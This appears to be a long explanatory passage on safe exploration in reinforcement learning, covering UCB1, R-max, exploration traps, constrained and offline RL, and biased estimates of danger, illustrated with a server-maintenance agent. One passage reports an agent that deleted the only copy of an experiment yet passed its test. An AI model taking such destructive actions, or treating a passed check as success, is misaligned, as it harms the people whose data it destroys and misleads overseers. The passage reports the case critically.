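The planner never runs command C, so it never learns whether C would have repaired the server. Algorithms designed to explore run C first. They assume that each action's value is at the top of the range that the data allow, which researchers call *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. The range is widest for the actions with the fewest trials, so those actions look the most promising.

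Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) introduced the best-known rule of this kind in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. They named it UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". It applies to bandit problems in which every reward lies between 0 and 1. In each round, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of rounds so far and *n* is the number of trials of that action. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the agent tries the action and grows slowly while the agent neglects it.

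Suppose a command earns 1 if it fixes the fault and 0 if it doesn't, and that A has fixed 80% of faults and B 30%. After 310 rounds, the values are:

| Command | Trials | Average reward | Bonus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 300 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| B | 10 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 1.37 |
| C | 0 | none | infinite | infinite |

UCB1 therefore starts with C. It tries C again after one failure, because the bonus after a single trial is still 3.4. Even if C fails every time, the agent runs it seven times before turning to B, and it ranks B above A despite B's much worse record. The rule also doesn't score harm separately, so a run that wipes the server scores 0, the same as a run that leaves the fault in place.

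### Why optimism works when mistakes are cheap

If an action turns out to be as good as the agent's optimistic estimate, the agent gains by trying it. If the action turns out to be worse, the trial lowers the estimate, and after enough trials the agent rarely chooses it.

Auer and colleagues turn this into a proof. UCB1 can pick a worse action only if at least one of three conditions holds: the best action has been so unlucky that its true average lies above its upper bound, the worse action has been so lucky that its true average lies below its lower bound, or the worse action has had too few trials for its bonus to fall below half the gap between their true averages. The first two become extremely unlikely as *t* grows. The third no longer holds once the worse action has had 8 ln *t* / gap² trials. With a gap of 0.5, the agent picks the worse action at most about 299 times on average in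 10,000 rounds, and at most about 446 times in a million. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins had shown in 1985 that any rule that performs well across such problems must make a number of mistakes that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

In the two-armed game described earlier, a player who tried each arm once and then followed the averages had a 1/9 chance of abandoning the better arm for good. Under UCB1, an abandoned arm's bonus keeps growing until it is large enough to bring the player back.

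Commands also change the servers they run on, so the agent needs a version of this idea for Markov decision processes. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) introduced one called *R-max*, in which the agent plans with a deliberately optimistic model. In the model, any action the agent hasn't tried often enough in a given state leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. The agent follows the best plan in this model. If the plan includes an unfamiliar action, the agent collects data on it, and after enough trials it replaces the imaginary outcome with the observed frequencies. If the plan avoids unfamiliar actions even though the model overrates them, the familiar ones must already be close to the best available. The agent is therefore always either doing well or learning something. This argument gave a formal justification for optimism, which earlier researchers had used as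 a heuristic.

"Enough trials" can mean a very large number. For a world with ten states, a ten-step planning horizon and a permitted error of a tenth of the maximum reward, the formula in the proof requires 64 billion trials of each action in each state. Anyone using the algorithm in practice would choose far fewer, but the algorithm needs some repetition. After a command has wiped the server once, the model records the poor reward but still represents the command as leading to the imaginary paradise.

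### Where the argument breaks

If an agent has two commands, one that always fixes the fault and one that always wipes the server, UCB1 wipes the server 17 times in 10,000 rounds. That is a regret of 17 out of a possible 10,000, which is excellent by the usual standard. It is also acceptable if a technician can restore the server in a minute. But if the first wipe destroys the only copy of something, the other 9,999 rounds don't make up for the loss.

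Limiting each reward to between 0 and 1 doesn't solve this, because an action can also prevent the agent from earning any further rewards. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. The direct route takes ten steps, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, so an algorithm that treated each trip as a separate round would correctly learn that the direct route earns more per trip. But a robot that always takes it will make 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a lifetime total of about 8,900 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total after 112 trips and continues to earn points.

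Brafman and Tennenholtz consider their results interesting mainly for worlds in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Suppose every action but one leads from the starting state to somewhere bad. An agent with no prior knowledge can't guess which action is the exception, so they expect it to learn good behaviour only in states it can visit many times. They therefore judge a policy by its results from the worst starting state. In a world with a trap, that state may be the trap itself, so an agent stuck there can still meet the standard.

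### The agent that has to try everything

The theorem by Cohen and colleagues mentioned at the start shows that no *asymptotically optimal* agent can explore thoroughly and still stay out of traps, whatever algorithm it uses. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it is guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. For such an agent, every event, including its own destruction, will either happen or become inaccessible.

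Here, an event is "accessible" if a recognisable kind of situation recurs forever and some course of action, when started from that situation, causes the event within a fixed number of steps with at least some fixed probability ε. The theorem also assumes that near-maximal reward cannot be sustained forever.

The proof compares the real world with a far-fetched alternative. Suppose the agent has wiped a server five times and never does so again. The alternative world is identical except that a sixth wipe would bring the maximum reward forever after. The agent's whole history fits both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In the alternative world, it keeps passing up a perfect future, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore wipe a server a sixth time, and by the same argument a seventh. This applies to every course of action that a computer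 could carry out. If each attempt at something has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is below 1 in 20,000.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that only have to be optimal on average over time, covering events that the agent has the opportunity to cause in a steady share of its steps. They also report that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything in this way, even when the assumption about near-maximal reward fails. One of them, the Thompson sampling agent, repeatedly picks a world-model at random according to its posterior and acts for a while as if that model were true. It will therefore sometimes act on a false model that predicts great rewards for a dangerous action.

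*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) has since added to the class of such agents one that needs no model of its environment and comes within any chosen margin of optimal. The theorem doesn't strictly cover an agent that is only nearly optimal, but this one picks a random action at a constant rate, which has the same effect. With three commands and a 1% rate of random actions, it runs each command at random about once in 300 decisions, however badly the earlier runs went.

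The designer of a maintenance agent can't learn from the theorem how soon disaster will come, and its conclusion depends on taking seriously the possibility that the sixth wipe leads to paradise. A designer who gives that possibility no weight avoids the conclusion but also gives up the guarantee. The paper includes an example from a co-author's childhood, when he wondered whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He never tested it, and so accepted that he might be missing out.

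A Bayesian agent can also choose to stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always pays 1/2. Another pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never pay. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. If the action starts paying at step 200, the agent will not detect the change. Given the theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable.

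### One harm for each dangerous action

An agent that only has to identify the dangerous actions has an easier task than one looking for the best action. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study this task in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*. Their simplest algorithm, the Flawless Inspector, keeps a list of candidate actions, tries them in any order, and crosses an action off the first time it does harm. It never discards a completely harmless action, and as long as it keeps trying everything on the list, it eventually finds every dangerous one.

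If an action has harm probability *p*, the first harm takes 1/*p* trials on average. Identifying an action that does harm one time in 1,000 takes an average of 1,000 trials and requires the action to do harm once. Half of such actions do harm within 693 trials, but 5% go about 3,000 trials without doing any. The agent has recorded no harm from A or B, so both would stay on the list.

Suppose the agent has 100 commands, five of which do harm one time in 1,000. It picks at random from those still on its list and removes a command once it does harm. On average it needs about 222,000 runs to find all five, and only 5,000 of these use a dangerous command. Exactly five runs do harm. The number of mistakes is therefore limited however long the agent continues, whereas under UCB1 it grows forever.

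The Flawless Inspector would eventually discard every command that isn't perfectly safe, which for most servers might mean all of them. So Castellano and colleagues offer a Relaxed Inspector that tolerates some harm. Suppose the agent wants to reject commands that do harm more than 1% of the time and keep those that do harm less than 0.5% of the time. After each run, it compares how likely the command's record is under each rate, and rejects the command once the record is 20 times as likely under 1% as under 0.5%. This is like the earlier gambler who had to turn $1 into $20, except that the bets are now on harm. The chance of ever rejecting a command with a rate below 0.5% is at most 5%. By their formula, identifying a command that does harm just over 1% of the time takes about 1,500 trials, about 15 of which do harm. There is no guarantee for commands between the two rates.

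Sometimes harm appears only several steps after the action that led to it. A third algorithm handles this by working backwards. Once it has marked every action available in some state as dangerous, it also marks any action that leads to that state, without another harm having to occur.

Castellano and colleagues say that some harm during training is unavoidable because their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment. One harm for each dangerous command may be acceptable if the harm is a service that needs restarting, but if command C destroys irreplaceable data, the inspector learns this by destroying the data.

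### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about harm

The agent can avoid some of this by estimating reward and harm separately. It assumes that each policy's reward and harm are both at the top of their ranges, which for harm is the *pessimistic* choice. It then picks the policy with the highest possible reward among those whose highest possible harm is within a limit. The agent can still favour an action because its benefits are uncertain, but uncertainty about its dangers can now rule the action out. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) presents a recent relative of SafeOpt that likewise adds a new state to its safe set only when a pessimistic bound allows it.

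At the start, however, the agent may know so little that no policy passes. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls this a central difficulty of the approach. The usual solution is to give the agent a fallback policy already known to be safe. *DOPE* (2021) argues that this is necessary if the limit has to hold throughout learning, because the agent wouldn't otherwise know which policy is safe to try first. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), the agent follows the fallback until its estimates are good enough to guarantee that some policy passes.

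The fallback must be safer than the limit requires, and the difference gives the agent room to explore. Suppose the limit is a 5% chance of harm per decision and the fallback is command A, whose upper bound is 0.99%. The bound for C is 100%, so the agent can't choose C every time, but it can run C 4% of the time and A otherwise, because the combined risk is then at most 5%. It could instead run B, whose bound is 26%, 16% of the time. After ten runs of C without harm, the agent can run C 16% of the time too, and after 59 it can run C every time.

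An agent can learn about an untried command this way, but a limit on average harm can be weak protection. If C always wipes the server, an agent with a 4% chance of choosing C in each decision has a 98% chance of wiping the server at least once in 100 decisions, even though every decision is within the limit. To guard against a catastrophe, the limit would have to cover the agent's whole future, which would reduce C's share to nearly zero.

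The choice of fallback also needs evidence, because doing nothing can be risky. In an earlier example, leaving the fault alone carried a 10% risk of losing data.

### Two recent designs compared

Pessimism can also keep an agent from exploring enough to find a safe solution. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated maze that has two routes to the goal. The short route usually carries a penalty of 2, but the penalty is 20 if a guard is present. The long route always carries a penalty of 4. The agent has to keep the average penalty of its worst 5% of attempts below 5, so only the long route is acceptable. An existing cautious algorithm, WCSAC, often took neither route. The researchers think it overestimated the long route's penalty and so didn't explore that route enough.

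The ORAC algorithm trains several estimators of cost and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. During exploration, it optimistically favours actions whose reward might be high and whose cost might be low. The maintenance agent would therefore treat C as possibly excellent and possibly harmless. The table shows how many of ten training runs ended with the agent taking the long route.

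| Chance of a guard | Ordinary algorithm | WCSAC | ORAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 10% | 0 | 3 | 8 |

The ordinary algorithm uses only average cost, so it always took the short route. In two harder navigation tasks, the differences between ORAC and WCSAC were small compared with the variation between runs, and both algorithms exceeded the stricter of two cost limits in one of the tasks. In a simulation of a building's energy use, ORAC earned more reward than WCSAC and stayed within the limit.

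All these results describe the finished policy. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC doesn't guarantee safety while it explores. That is fine in a simulator, where meeting the guard does no real harm, but ORAC would be a poor choice for trying commands on a live server.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that also aims for safety during learning. It starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old data. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in this attempt to a pessimistic estimate of what the action will cost if the cautious policy takes over afterwards. If the total would exceed the budget, the cautious policy takes over immediately. For example, if the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4, it goes ahead when the estimate is 5 but hands over to the cautious policy when the estimate is 7.

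The agent does its riskier experiments in a learned model of the world. There, an attempt ends whenever the cautious policy would have had to take over, and the agent receives only a low estimate of the reward that policy would have received. It therefore learns to find better routes that don't trigger a takeover. The agent uses the same measure of uncertainty as a bonus when it plans for reward and as a penalty when it estimates cost.

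Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost of every attempt within the budget, and that its average regret per attempt shrinks towards zero. The proof requires a safe starting policy and known limits on how sharply the environment can vary, including the RKHS norm, which Fiedler and colleagues found no practical way to determine. The version they tested replaces the mathematical model with a set of neural networks and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree, so its safety depends on how well that disagreement matches the real errors.

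The algorithm stayed within the cost limits throughout training on all five simulated tasks in which the environment differed from the one used to train the cautious policy. No other algorithm that respected the limits did clearly better. It was also trained on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. In five repetitions, it earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

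*SHAPO* (2026) keeps pessimism low early in learning, so as not to suppress exploration, and raises it as the agent gains experience. This gives the agent the least protection when it knows the least, which seems wrong if an early mistake could be catastrophic.

SOOPER's guarantee limits only the expected cost of an attempt, so a rare attempt can still go very badly. It also assumes that the agent starts afresh after each attempt. Wendl and colleagues leave two harder problems for future work: keeping the agent out of particular dangerous states with high probability, and learning in a single run without resets. Someone can put a race car back on the starting line, but a maintenance agent that has deleted the only copy of an experiment cannot undo the deletion.

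## Why do algorithms that learn from fixed data avoid little-tried actions?

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent avoids harmful experiments by choosing a policy solely from a fixed record of what other people or programs did. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) presents this as a solution for fields such as medicine and education, where trial and error could hurt people and accurate simulators are hard to build. Hospitals and companies already log their normal operations, so collecting the data adds no danger.

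An offline agent can't test its estimates. If UCB1 overrates a command, it runs the command again and the estimate falls. An offline agent that makes the same error gets no new data to correct it before someone uses its policy.

### The lucky command

Suppose the maintenance agent receives a log in which command A fixed 80% of faults in 300 runs and B fixed 30% in ten. Command E was run once and fixed the fault, so an agent that picks the highest average will pick E. But a command that fixes only a quarter of faults still has a 25% chance of a perfect record after one run. If the log contained ten such commands with one run each, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them had a perfect record.

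Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove that a longer record need not solve the problem. Whatever its length, there are cases in which the best action makes up more than 90% of the record and the highest-average rule still loses almost 0.3 per decision on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They instead subtract a penalty from each average and pick the action with the highest result:

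average reward − √(ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*))

Here *n* is the number of runs of the action, *k* is the number of actions, and δ is the permitted chance that any of the averages is off by more than its penalty. An action with no runs gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. With four commands and δ = 5%, the results are:

| Command | Runs | Average reward | Penalty | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
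| A | 300 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| B | 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| E | 1 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.59 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The result is a *lower confidence bound* on the command's true average, and A now ranks first by a wide margin. Rewards can't fall below zero here, so a negative bound means only that the data don't establish a minimum average above zero.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, trace the original mistake to a *spurious correlation* between the agent's choice and the errors in its estimates. If the agent chose a command without looking at the results, the expected error in that command's average would be zero. An agent that picks the highest average favours commands with positive errors, and the commands with the fewest runs tend to have the largest errors. To correct for this, the algorithm subtracts the exploration bonus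 from each command's average as a penalty, instead of adding it.

### What the agent can count on

Jiang and Xie give a short proof that the penalty works. Suppose that every average is within its penalty of the true value. The chosen command is then at least as good as its own lower bound, which is at least as high as A's lower bound. The agent therefore loses at most the gap between A's true value and A's lower bound, which can't exceed twice A's penalty, or 0.18. The errors for B and E don't affect this limit. If the agent instead picked the highest average, its loss would depend on the largest error among all the commands.

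The same argument applies to comparisons with any other command, but is informative only if the log contains many runs of that command. The agent can't rule out that C fixes every fault, so choosing A over C could lose up to 0.29 per decision.

When an agent takes several actions in a row, Jin and colleagues apply the penalty at every step. Their *pessimistic value iteration* starts from the last step and works backwards, calculating for each action in each state:

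value = estimated reward + estimated future value − penalty for uncertainty

The algorithm raises negative results to zero. The value of a state is the value of its best action, and this becomes the "future value" for the previous step.

Suppose the agent can put a faulty server into maintenance mode or recovery mode before attempting a repair. The log has many examples of both switches, so each has a penalty of only 0.05. In maintenance mode, one repair command has an average reward of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.1, so its value is 0.8. In recovery mode, technicians usually took over by hand, and the log has only one repair by command, which succeeded. That command's average reward is 1 but its penalty is 1.6, so its value is zero. Switching to maintenance mode therefore has a value of 0.75, and switching to recovery mode has a value of zero. The agent avoids recovery mode, even though the log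 has many examples of the switch, because it has too little data on repairs by command after the switch.

Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the total penalty expected along the best policy's path. Large penalties elsewhere do not affect this bound.

### Coverage

Researchers measure how well a record covers a policy by dividing how often the policy would take each action in each state by how often that combination appears in the record. The largest of these ratios is the policy's *concentrability coefficient*. The log above has 311 runs, so the coefficient is 1.04 for always running A, 31 for always running B and 311 for always running E. Dividing 311 by the coefficient gives the number of useful runs: 300 for A, 10 for B and one for E.

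States matter in the same way. If a policy would face a full disk in 10% of its decisions, but the disk is full in only 0.1% of the recorded decisions, the coefficient is at least 100. A record of 10,000 decisions would include only about ten made with a full disk.

A pessimistic agent needs only *single-policy coverage*, meaning a record that covers one good policy. An agent that trusts its averages needs a record that covers every policy it might choose, which Jiang and Xie point out can be impossible in practice. If each sequence of commands leaves the server in a different state, and there are three possible commands at each of ten steps, the record would have to include all 59,049 sequences.

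For a policy that runs C, the coefficient is infinite. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that reliable improvement is then impossible without further assumptions, and advises against deploying a policy when coverage is poor. The Heaven or Hell problem is an extreme example.

### Judging a policy from other policies' data

*Off-policy evaluation* uses the existing log to estimate a new policy's results before it is deployed. The simplest method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to the runs that the new policy would make more often than the old one did. Jiang and Xie state that this works only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

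Suppose the new policy runs A half the time and C half the time. The log has no runs of C to reweight, so C contributes nothing to the estimated reward, which is 0.40. A common variant, which divides by the total weight, gives 0.80, as if C were as good as A. If A's 80% is accurate, the true reward could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90.

Leaving an action out of the calculation is a cautious mistake when the agent is estimating reward, but a reckless one when it is estimating harm. A did no harm in 300 runs and C has no runs, so both versions of the calculation give the new policy a harm probability of zero. If C always wipes the server, the true probability is at least 50%.

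Even when the log includes every action, long sequences are a problem because the weights multiply. If the old policy chose between two commands at random for 20 steps, only about one recorded sequence in a million will match a new policy that always runs the first command. Jiang and Xie describe better methods, which estimate the value of each action in each state and so don't need whole matching sequences. Some can handle an action missing from the log if the agent assumes that values depend in a simple way on features the missing action shares with others, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends on that assumption.

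### Why a pessimistic policy can still be dangerous

A policy can satisfy all these guarantees and still do a lot of harm, because they concern reward, and harm that nobody recorded doesn't lower any estimate. In the case described at the start, an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment but passed its test, so an offline agent would learn from that run that deleting the largest directory earns a full score. The penalty for C doesn't measure danger either, because it would be the same whether C wiped disks or listed files.

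The guarantees are also relative. Suppose a log contains only two commands, each run 1,000 times. The first wiped the server in 40% of runs and the second in 60%, and all the remaining runs fixed the fault. The agent will pick the first command, because the rule always returns some action.

If the log records harm separately, the agent can calculate an upper bound on each command's probability of harm and reject commands whose bound exceeds a limit. Which commands it rejects depends heavily on how it calculates the bound. Many proofs use *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean. After *n* harmless trials, it gives a 95% upper bound of √(ln 20 / (2*n*)). The table compares this with the exact bound for data with no failures.

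| Harmless trials | Hoeffding bound | Exact bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (command B) | 39% | 26% |
| 300 (command A) | 7% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.7% | 0.01% |

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any outcomes between 0 and 1, so its margin allows for the most variable case, a command that does harm half the time. A long harmless record rules that case out, but the margin depends only on the number of trials, not on their results. Halving the Hoeffding bound therefore takes four times as many trials, while halving the exact bound takes only about twice as many.

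Suppose the agent may run only commands with a bound below 5%. It can run A if it uses the exact bound, which falls below 5% after 59 harmless trials, but not if it uses Hoeffding's, which requires about 600.

Some theoretical penalties are much larger. For problems with more than one kind of situation, Rashidinejad and colleagues use a penalty of the form √(2000 × ln(…)/*n*). With two situations and four commands, A's penalty after 300 runs in one situation would be about 6, although the highest possible reward is 1. Applied literally, this would rank A below C, whose penalty stays at 1, until A had about 3,600 runs. The factor of 2,000 is there to make the proof work, and an engineer would have to choose a smaller one by other means.

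### Overestimating danger on purpose

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to apply this kind of pessimism to harm. It adapts a technique from offline learning for agents that still explore. A neural network, the *safety critic*, estimates the probability that an action will lead to a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. Training fits these estimates to the data, but also raises them for actions the current policy favours and lowers them for actions already in the data. An action the policy favours but has rarely tried therefore gets a higher risk estimate than it would from fitting the data alone.

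Before acting, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks the critic's estimate. If the estimate is too high, it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

In simulated tasks with robot arms, vehicles and a four-legged robot, this reduced catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. But the agents still failed quite a few times when the researchers set the permitted failure probability to zero. The researchers blame the critic's large errors early in training, before it had learned to recognise danger. Like Castellano and colleagues, they consider some failures unavoidable for an agent that starts without data.

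### Learning to avoid harm from a fixed record

An offline agent can learn about danger from other people's failures rather than its own. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a common version of the task, which is to maximise expected reward while limiting both expected cost and how far the policy departs from the recorded behaviour. The second limit keeps the agent near actions it has data on.

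A limit on expected cost still permits some harm, so recent methods also try to identify states from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) starts with all the states in which no harm is occurring. It then repeatedly removes states from which the recorded behaviour is unlikely to reach another remaining state without harm. After 20 rounds, the agent should be able to avoid harm for at least 20 steps from any state that remains.

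The agent imitates the best low-cost runs in the record. Before each action, one network estimates the chance that the action will do no harm, and another estimates the chance that it will lead to a state in the set. If either estimate is below 99%, the agent switches to whichever of ten similar actions has the lowest predicted cost.

This method met the average cost limit on all 17 simulated robot and driving tasks. An older method, CPQ, uses deliberately high cost estimates. These made it too cautious on the nine driving tasks, where it met the limit on all of them but earned a negative reward on each. It still exceeded the limit on four of the eight robot tasks.

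Wang and Zhang also prove that their method finds safe states, but only those from which the recorded behaviour is reasonably likely to stay safe. The proof assumes that an action always has the same effect in a given state and that the estimates are accurate enough. If command C were the only command that could rescue a server, the method would class that server as beyond rescue.

The records in those tests included harmful runs, which helped the method learn what was dangerous. Records from dangerous settings often contain few harmful runs, because someone steps in before anything goes wrong. If technicians always take over when a disk is 98% full, the log will show a nearly full disk and no harm. To test this problem, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, removed all the harmful data from the records of 17 simulated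 tasks. Each of the six existing methods they tried met the cost limit on at most three tasks. The table shows some of the results, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average reward | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain imitation | 0 of 17 | 0.36 | 4.4 |
| CCAC, with conservative cost estimates | 3 of 17 | 0.08 | 12.6 |
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 0.50 | 10.7 |
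| FISOR with added knowledge of danger | 15 of 17 | 0.14 | 0.6 |

CCAC did the most harm on average, and in the three tasks where it stayed within the limit, its reward was zero or negative. Conservative estimates were of little use without examples of harm to learn from.

Xue and colleagues supplied the missing knowledge by giving a language model a written description of the danger. The model turned it into a program that labels states as unsafe, erring on the side of caution. A second model, trained on the harmless record, simulated what might follow from the recorded states, producing imaginary accidents to learn from. Adding this to three of the existing methods raised the number of tasks within the limit from 0–2 to 8–15, though average rewards fell by half or more. They also kept 100 harmful examples per task to check the labelling program, so the method still used a little real experience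 of harm.

### Does pessimism only copy the record?

Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when an agent's penalty for little-tried actions is extremely large, the agent merely imitates whoever produced the record. The differences between average rewards then hardly affect its choice, and it picks the most common action in the record.

Copying works very well when the record comes from an expert. If the expert chose the best action two-thirds of the time, the most common action in a record of 100 decisions is almost certainly the best one, and the expected loss is below 0.3% of the reward scale. But copying can fail completely once the best action makes up less than half of the record. Suppose a log contains 600 runs of a command that fixed 50% of faults and 400 runs of one that fixed 80%. An imitator picks the first command because it is more common. A pessimistic agent using the ordinary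 penalty picks the second, because the lower bound on its success rate is 0.73, compared with 0.44 for the first.

A pessimistic agent can also combine parts of different runs. Suppose half the runs in a log have a good first step and a bad second one, and the other half have the reverse. If both first steps lead to the same state, pessimistic value iteration can join the two good steps, although no run in the log contains both. Jin and colleagues do not limit how much the resulting policy may differ from the recorded one.

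The objection is stronger against methods that impose such a limit or start from imitation. When Wang and Zhang removed the safety check from their agent, so that it only imitated the best low-cost runs, it earned more reward on the robot tasks than the full method, and its average cost came close to the cost limit. Most of the agent's skill therefore came from imitation, while the safety check reduced harm.

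The objection is correct for command C. UCB1 would run C first because it has no data on C, while a pessimistic agent ranks C last for the same reason. Unless someone adds a run of C to the log, the pessimistic agent will keep choosing A, even if C would fix every fault without risk.

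## How does choosing one's own experience distort estimates of danger?

The pessimistic agent avoids command C by design. An agent without such a rule can also avoid a useful command or trust a dangerous one, because its early results affect which commands it keeps running and therefore what it learns next.

Suppose 1,000 maintenance agents each run the same command ten times. The command does harm in 5% of runs, and each agent estimates this rate by dividing harms by runs. About 599 agents see no harm and estimate zero. Another 315 see one harm and estimate 10%, and the remaining 86 see more and estimate at least 20%. The estimates average 5%, the true rate, but 60% of the agents have seen nothing to suggest that the command is dangerous. If the harm rate were 1%, 90% of the agents would see no harm.

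### Why bad luck lasts longer than good luck

Now suppose that the agents tolerate harm rates of up to 8%. The 401 agents that saw harm stop using the command, although its true rate is acceptable. The 599 that saw none run it another 90 times and cause an average of 4.5 harms each. Only about six of them have still seen no harm after 100 runs, and the average estimate among the 599 rises from zero to 4.5%. The agents that stopped keep their first estimates, which average 12.5%. The average estimate across all 1,000 agents is therefore 7.7%, about 1.5 times the true rate.

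Denrell and March (2001) called this the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March argue that the effect can make people and organisations look averse to risk and novelty even if they have no such preference.

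They also find that slower learning reduces the effect but leads to more harm. If the agents waited for 20 runs before judging the command, 26% would give it up instead of 40%. But a command with a 20% harm rate would then do harm an average of four times per agent, instead of twice, before the agent judged it. The lucky agents in the example also learn the true rate only by causing about 2,700 harms between them.

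Agents can avoid the bias by pooling their records instead of averaging their estimates, though an agent working alone has no other records to pool. Together, the 1,000 agents recorded about 3,200 harms in 63,900 runs, or 5%. Giving up early changes how many runs an agent contributes, but not the chance of harm on any of those runs.

The effect also matters for systems that improve themselves. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) models one that tests changes to its own video-analysis software. The system drops any change that does worse than the current version in its first trial, and reconsiders only 7.6% of those it drops. First trials are noisy, and the model assumes that they understate the benefit by about one percentage point. In the model, a change that would improve results by 0.65 points has a 54% chance of being dropped permanently. Six of 12 relevant runs never adopted such a change, which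 fits the model, but 12 runs are too few to show that first trials understate the benefit.

### Cutting back instead of giving up

An unlucky agent might use the command less often instead of abandoning it. If each of the 401 unlucky agents runs it another ten times, while the lucky ones still run it another 90, the average estimate over all agents falls from 7.7% to 6.2%. This is still too high because the unlucky first ten runs make up half of an unlucky agent's record, while the lucky first ten make up only a tenth of a lucky agent's.

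*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that this bias arises for any distribution of results, as long as agents take larger second samples after better first ones. In one example, a learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average result is positive and once more if it is negative. The option's true average is zero, but 59% of learners end up with a negative average. The bias disappears as the learner keeps sampling. Until then, a firm that hires fewer graduates from a university after a few bad experiences will tend to underrate that university, even if it weighs all its evidence fairly.

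### Why most Bayesian learners underestimate an option

Denrell shows that most Bayesian learners end up with a low opinion of their option, even though they take the size of their sample into account and their beliefs are correct on average.

Suppose that half of all commands are dangerous and that a quick test gives the right answer 80% of the time. Each of 1,000 agents tests one command, and 500 get a warning. Of these 500 commands, 400 are dangerous, so the agents correctly put the probability of danger at 80% and stop using them. The other 500 agents keep using their commands and eventually learn for certain whether they are dangerous, which 100 are and 400 are not. As a result, 600 agents think that their command is probably dangerous, although only 500 commands are. The agents' average estimate of the probability of danger is still 50%, because 500 of those 600 agents are only 80%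 sure that their command is dangerous, while the other 400 agents are certain that theirs is safe.

Denrell finds the same pattern when the true averages of the options follow a bell curve centred on zero. The learners again take two samples, then ten more if their belief is positive or one more if it is negative. Half the options have a negative average, but 53.4% of learners end up believing that theirs does. The figure is 57.7% when the results are noisier. "Underestimate" here means believing that an option is worse than the average of all options, rather than worse than its own true value.

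A Bayesian agent therefore shouldn't judge a command safer just because it stopped testing early. Its 80% is the right probability given what it knows. Stopping early leaves 100 safe commands unused, and an agent can reduce that number only by gathering more evidence. Someone who consults many such agents should average their probabilities instead of counting how many think a command is dangerous.

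### How people treat rare harms

A doctor who has given 1,000 children the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough has probably never seen the seizures that follow about 1 in 14,000 vaccinations, but a parent can read about them in a minute. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) uses this example to explain why doctors and patients may disagree about the same risk.

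In a test of the idea with 100 students, half read descriptions of gambles. The others clicked on two buttons to sample the results as often as they liked before choosing one to play for money. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is a slightly larger loss on average. Only 36% of those who read the descriptions took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

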